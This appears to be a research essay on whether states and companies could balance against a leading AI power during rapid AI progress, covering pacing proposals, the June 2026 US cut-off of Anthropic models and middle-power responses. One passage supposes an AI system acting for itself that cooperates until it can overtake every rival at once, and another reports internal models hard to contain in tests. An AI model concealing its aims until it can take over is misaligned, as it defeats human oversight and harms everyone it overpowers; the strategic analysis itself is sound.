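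China is further behind in computing power. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares two sites rather than the countries' total capacity. If AI did all the research, a project with 7 percent of another's computing power would have 7 percent as many AI researchers. Under the earlier assumption that doubling the workforce raises output by 50 percent, it would do about a fifth as much research. It would fall further behind every month unless it could copy or steal enough from the leader to make up the difference.

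A shortage of computing power therefore matters more once AI does the research. Today a rival can partly make up for the shortage with talented people, but after full automation most of its researchers would be programs that need chips to run.

### Why we cannot just scale history down

Faster AI progress would leave rivals worse off only if coalitions did not speed up as much. At ten times the speed, Prussia's 19 months between its first two wars would become about two months, and the eight months between Napoleon's victories over Prussia and Russia would become 24 days. If coalitions also formed ten times faster, an alliance that once took eight months would take 24 days as well.

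Coalitions have not sped up like this in the past, even when communication and travel did. The governments that negotiated the North Atlantic Treaty had telephones and aircraft, but they took slightly longer to agree than the alliance against Louis XIV had 280 years earlier. Ministers had to decide what they wanted, win over their colleagues and parliaments, and judge whether the others would keep their word. Faster messages do little to speed this up, although Britain's promise to Poland shows that a frightened government can move quickly when there is little to negotiate.

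Ord expects an intelligence explosion to widen this difference, because it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than society's ability to understand and respond to them. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today and rivals still took eight months after the alarm to form a coalition, the leader would by then have made almost seven years of progress at today's pace.

If the leader's conquests involve armies, making research and planning ten times faster would shorten the intervals between conquests by less than a factor of ten. Suppose research and planning take half of a 19-month interval, and production and movement take the other half. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and the second half takes as long as before, the interval falls to about ten and a half months. Rivals would have time to sign a treaty before the next attack, but probably not to build an army.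 The interval could shrink much more for an attack that consists mostly of software.

### How much time a deliberate delay would buy

The leader could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

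The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run may give everybody else much less than six extra weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the time is not lost because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can presumably use whatever the researchers learn in those six weeks.

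Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help develop the next one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones, assuming the rule applies throughout takeoff. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

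| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. But the delays do not simply add up, because the company keeps working with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and supposes, for the sake of argument, that Claude would need only six more generations to reach a critical level. If work stopped completely for 14 days each time, the six stops would add 84 days, more than twice the 37 in the table.

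These estimates all rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they are not independent of each other. If they are roughly right, the six-week delay would make no difference to any coalition in the historical table, where even the fastest pledge took 16 days. A 60-day waiting period would matter more. Its 126 days are about half the time the first alliance against Louis XIV needed, and longer than the time from Napoleon's landing to Waterloo.

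A delay by one company also gives its competitors a chance to overtake it. The coalition would then face a different leader on nearly the old schedule. A rule slowing all American companies would avoid part of this problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rule would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The American lead would then shrink by less than the length of the delay.

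Stopping all research would give rivals far more time than delaying one training run, because they would gain a day for every day of the halt. If a coalition needed eight months to form and would otherwise come four months too late, the halt would have to last four months.

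## Whether rivals would see a first defeat, and how they have responded so far

Delaying the leader helps its rivals only if something has already alarmed them. In the historical cases, that was usually an invasion or a neighbor's defeat. An AI leader might never give rivals such a warning. It could outgrow other countries without attacking them, keep its best systems to itself, or overtake everyone at once. Rivals would then have to react to less dramatic signs, a few of which appeared in 2026.

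### Outgrowing the rest without a war

A Forethought essay on middle powers argues that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States might then produce 99 percent of the world's output without having to defeat anyone.

Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, while all other economies grow by 5 percent a year. It outproduces the rest of the world combined after about 20 months. After eight years the others are almost 50 percent richer than when they started, but their share of world output has dropped from 75 percent to less than 2 percent. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast. Still, the example shows why this kind of defeat might not frighten people in the other countries, since they would be better off every year and their countries would have lost no territory.

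Rivals would almost certainly notice growth like this. The leader would have to buy enormous numbers of chips and build many power stations and factories, and its trade figures would soon look very strange. But for a long time these signs would look like commercial success, and many countries would share in it. States seldom united against the leading sea powers that Levy and Thompson studied, which mostly wanted to trade and left their neighbors' territory alone.

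The essay also gives a reason the leader might not pull so far ahead. AI creates most of its value together with factories, workers, experts and established suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, the owners of everything else could keep a large part of the gains, but only as long as other countries can buy the best AI.

A country with a tiny share of world output can remain independent, as Fearon's example of North Korea shows. But it has less to bargain with, and according to the essay, middle powers will lose leverage the longer they wait. Their strongest source of leverage is that American AI depends on chips and chipmaking equipment from places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. But chips already delivered would keep working, so a later embargo would have less effect. If the leader's stock of chips doubles every year,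 an embargo that starts two years before the decisive moment leaves it with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, while one that starts six months before leaves it with 71 percent.

### Keeping the best systems back

A leader can also keep its best systems for itself. If it does so openly, rivals at least know that better systems exist. If it says nothing, they may keep comparing themselves with a public model that is no longer the leader's best.

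Some gap between a company's best internal and public models is normal, because companies test a model before they sell it. The faster progress is, the more a given wait widens that gap. Suppose a company's models double in capability every six months. If it releases each one after two months, its best internal system is about 1.3 times as capable as its best public one. If it waits eight months, the internal system is about 2.5 times as capable.

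Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

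The employees are in a good position to know, although the most worried ones may also have been the most willing to talk. "Far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or a great deal more. But Anthropic's behavior fits the report. When it announced its training delay a few days later, it also said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The public models are therefore probably weaker than what the leading companies have, though outsiders don't know by how much.

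They have some ways to find out more. Employees talk, as they did to Axios. Companies also like to publish impressive results, even for models that hardly anybody can use. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for example, reported that a model then available to only a few partners had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not managed to build a complete attack by itself. A foreign government could learn a fair amount from that.

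Data centers are hard to hide, too. Anyone can see the buildings and the power lines, and suppliers know how many chips they have delivered. If a company sells less AI but uses as much electricity as before, it is probably using more of its chips for its own work. But outsiders could not easily tell whether it was training a new model, running ordinary experiments or letting AI do the research.

Rivals can sometimes infer that a secret project exists when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. He could draw this conclusion because physicists had published freely until then. A company that has always kept its most valuable research secret reveals less when it stops publishing.

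### Overtaking everyone at once

There may be no first victim if the leader becomes able to defeat every rival at about the same time. An AI system acting for itself might cooperate until that moment. Rivals would then have to recognize the danger from the leader's growth alone, as in the faster of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, where the leader's first attack came too late to warn anybody.

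Rivals could badly underestimate the leader's progress by counting its chips. If the leader's stock of chips doubles in a year while its software becomes eight times as efficient, its capacity to run AI researchers grows 16-fold. Rivals who count chips or measure power use would see only a doubling.

An assessment like METR's comes closer to what rivals need to know, but it depends on the company's cooperation. A leader about to overtake everyone could refuse the next assessment. That refusal would be a warning, although some governments would accept the explanation that the company was protecting trade secrets.

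All these signs also have innocent explanations, which a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can choose to believe, but it would be much harder to believe an innocent explanation for a neighbor's defeat.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

The closest thing to a first defeat so far has been a loss of access to American AI. In early June 2026, foreigners were still gaining access to the best American models. Anthropic had let selected organizations in more than 15 countries use Mythos, its most advanced model, to look for weaknesses in their own computer systems. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that some of these organizations worked in health care, power and water. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public.

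Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sorting customers by nationality was impractical, so the company switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

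The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Allies had little reason to expect a compulsory measure. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up government checks on the most advanced models before release, but ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes those checks as voluntary.

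The European Commission responded within two days. On Sunday, 14 June, a spokesperson said that it was examining the consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The spokesperson also called the order another example of why Europe has to strengthen its technological sovereignty (roughly, depend less on foreign technology), according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). On Monday Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She asked for cooperation on powerful AI models and, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026), urged the EU to move quickly on measures to reduce its dependence.

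Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". He was on his way to a summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States. Chan (2026) of the Associated Press writes in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Carney took the episode as a reason to "build out and diversify".

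The summit opened in France on Monday, 15 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. A diplomat told reporters that the partners could be countries or companies.

At their 2026 summit, the G7 leaders issued a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU and the United States have to be strong partners in AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report. At a lunch with the leaders on the day of the statement, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led alliance that would set rules for AI. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind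 called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that Canada was in favor but nothing binding came of the proposal.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, the US government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its newest family of models, to only about 20 partners. The US government had approved each of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

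Both restrictions soon ended. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on the two Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, calls it the first American frontier model cleared for release through a government access process.

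### How the allies' response compares with past coalitions

The first official complaint came after two days, the first talks with the United States after three, and the G7 leaders' joint statement after five. In the historical cases, the fastest pledge, Britain's promise to Poland, came after 16 days. But Britain promised to go to war, while the G7 leaders, including the United States, promised to cooperate more closely.

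The allies mainly wanted their access back, and they asked the US government, which had taken it away, to restore it. None of these reports mentions a threat to withhold chips, equipment or anything else the United States needs.

It is also unclear whether their complaints made any difference. Lutnick's letter ending the controls, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, lists Anthropic's promises to its own government, which were to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The first organizations to get Mythos back were American, so the government's rules favored Americans for several days. Private pressure from allies may still have helped.

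At least one ally knew about Fable before its launch, because the British government's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A government learns much more from such tests than from counting chips. But Anthropic had invited the British testers, and the June order was broad enough to shut them out.

The cut-off was a mild test of how allies would respond. Foreigners could still use Anthropic's older models, American customers also lost the two newest ones, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. A government can complain within two days, but 18 days is too short to build a data center. A long cut-off that spared Americans might have caused much more alarm. Short cut-offs might also make a coalition less likely, if governments learn that access usually comes back when they wait.

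### What the middle powers said, agreed and built

Before the cut-off, at the World Economic Forum in January, Carney had already urged middle powers to act together, warning that countries without a seat at the table end up on the menu. He was speaking about pressure from great powers in general, but this is close to saying that middle powers would be next.

On 4 June, eight days before the order, he presented an AI strategy for Canada. He warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians (South China Morning Post, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*, 2026). The government wanted to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government committed $2.3 billion to Canadian AI and planned a national supercomputer by 2031.

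Canada had recognized the problem, but its difficulty was building something in time. Even if the supercomputer is ready at the start of 2031, four and a half years will have passed since the announcement. If Anthropic only keeps up the doubled speed that METR estimated, it will have made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about nine years at the earlier pace.

The table below separates talk, agreements, and things countries are building. It also shows whether each initiative includes the United States, because a coalition that includes the strongest party cannot be balancing against it.

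| Initiative in 2026 | State of the initiative | Includes the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Access for "trusted partners" (June) | Talks at the G7 summit | Yes, as the supplier |
| Alliance to set AI rules (June) | Proposal with Canadian support | Yes, as the leader |
| Canadian supercomputer (June) | Plan for 2031 | No |
| Canadian-German AI alliance (on display in September) | Agreement between two countries | No |
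| EU "gigafactories" (November) | Plan for seven large computing centers | No |
| Manchester Compact (November) | British proposal for 2027 | Yes, if the whole G20 joins |

The alliance between Canada and Germany is the clearest case of middle powers working together without the United States. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, reports that AI minister Evan Solomon presented it at a Canadian conference in September. The alliance is also commercial, since Canada's Cohere bought the German AI company Aleph Alpha earlier in the year. Cohere's chief executive wanted to extend the partnership to every G7 country, which would include the United States.

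EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, five months after the cut-off. Xinhua reported that von der Leyen said the seven planned gigafactories would cost about €30 billion and that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole. The gigafactories would account for about 6 percent of that minimum. They would still give European countries some computing power that Washington could not switch off, although most of the chips would probably come from American companies.

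Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek agreement on it. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham clearly saw the danger of an intelligence explosion, because he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would be an agreement with the leaders about how to handle AI. It has no text or signatories yet.

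In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explain why countries are doing such different things. They argue that the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how much better the best systems are than cheap or open alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

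Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap, so it is the most important scenario here. In it, one or a few companies have systems that others cannot copy, and the US government increasingly restricts access as the systems become useful for cyberattacks and war. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June restrictions as the beginnings of such a regime. For some countries, the best protection may be to control something essential to frontier AI, so that the United States has a reason not to cut them off. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and that many governments have not yet made any serious moves.

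This is sensible advice for a single country, but it may not help middle powers unite. A country that makes an indispensable part can bargain for access on its own. Once it has a good deal, it has less reason to risk that deal for a neighbor with nothing to offer. The United States could then satisfy the few countries it needs and ignore the rest. Trusted-partner access could have the same effect, because it lets the United States reward or exclude countries one at a time.

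Middle powers may also struggle to form an effective bloc. The Forethought essay does not recommend that they develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up with the United States would be very hard. One reader added that most of them are poorly placed to build data centers at huge scale, and asked whether they would stay together or make separate deals with Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada's approach as sovereign capacity, targeted laws and "issue-based coalitions". Such coalitions involve different partners for different problems, and no member has promised to stand by another that the United States cuts off.

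### Helping the leader, for a price

The Forethought essay recommends that the middle powers help the United States rather than form a coalition against it, and demand access to frontier AI, including military technology, in return. In the essay's view, the Americans need their allies because it is unclear whether the United States or China will win the race. If the Americans refuse access, the middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China instead.

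Most of this is bandwagoning, although the threat to change sides gives the weaker parties some bargaining power. The threat has to be believable, and the essay admits that selling chips to China instead of the United States is far outside what politicians currently consider. It would also mean relying on another power that might become dominant, so a country that fears being the next to fall after China would gain little, because it could instead be the next to fall after the United States.

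The bargain also has the commitment problem that Fearon described. Once the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need its allies and could stop giving them what it promised. The essay therefore suggests that the middle powers eventually demand the ability to destroy American data centers if their access ends. This resembles the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that the leader would have to agree to it.

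As a backup, the middle powers could demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. But the promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without that restriction. This would give a machine lasting control over the American military. Other countries would also find the promise hard to check, because they would have to know whether the American government could get around its own AI, which the essay compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

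The new computing centers are the closest the middle powers came to balancing in 2026. McCallion would call this internal balancing, since each country or bloc is building up its own strength. At their present size, the centers reduce dependence but do little to change who leads. The Canadian-German alliance is small-scale external balancing, if the term covers alliances meant to reduce dependence on a leader as well as those meant to stop the leader. But the middle powers used most of their diplomacy to stay on good terms with the United States and keep using its AI.

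The governments may still have understood their position. The United States protects many of them militarily, and until June it supplied them with better AI than they could build. Those that fear China more than the United States have good reason to prefer a dependent place in an American alliance. That choice becomes a bad one if the United States later gains a decisive strategic advantage, and by then they may be unable to reverse it.

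### What rival developers did

The AI companies have mostly responded by asking for rules that would slow all of them down. On 28 July, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

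Endorsing a slowdown commits a company to little while no law requires one. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

Weaker companies would be balancing if they pooled their chips or research to stop the strongest one from pulling away. Whatever the motives, this is not balancing, because the head of a leading company asked for limits on everybody and its competitors agreed. A common limit on speed can suit both sides, since it protects trailing companies from a runaway leader and lets the leader slow down without losing its place. The employees' letter also concerned the speed of automated development in general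 and did not target a leading competitor.

A speed limit could still help a coalition of states by giving governments more time to recognize the danger and respond. But commercial ties between AI companies often strengthen the front-runners. Google competes with Anthropic but has invested in it, and in 2025 agreed to supply it with up to a million of Google's AI chips.
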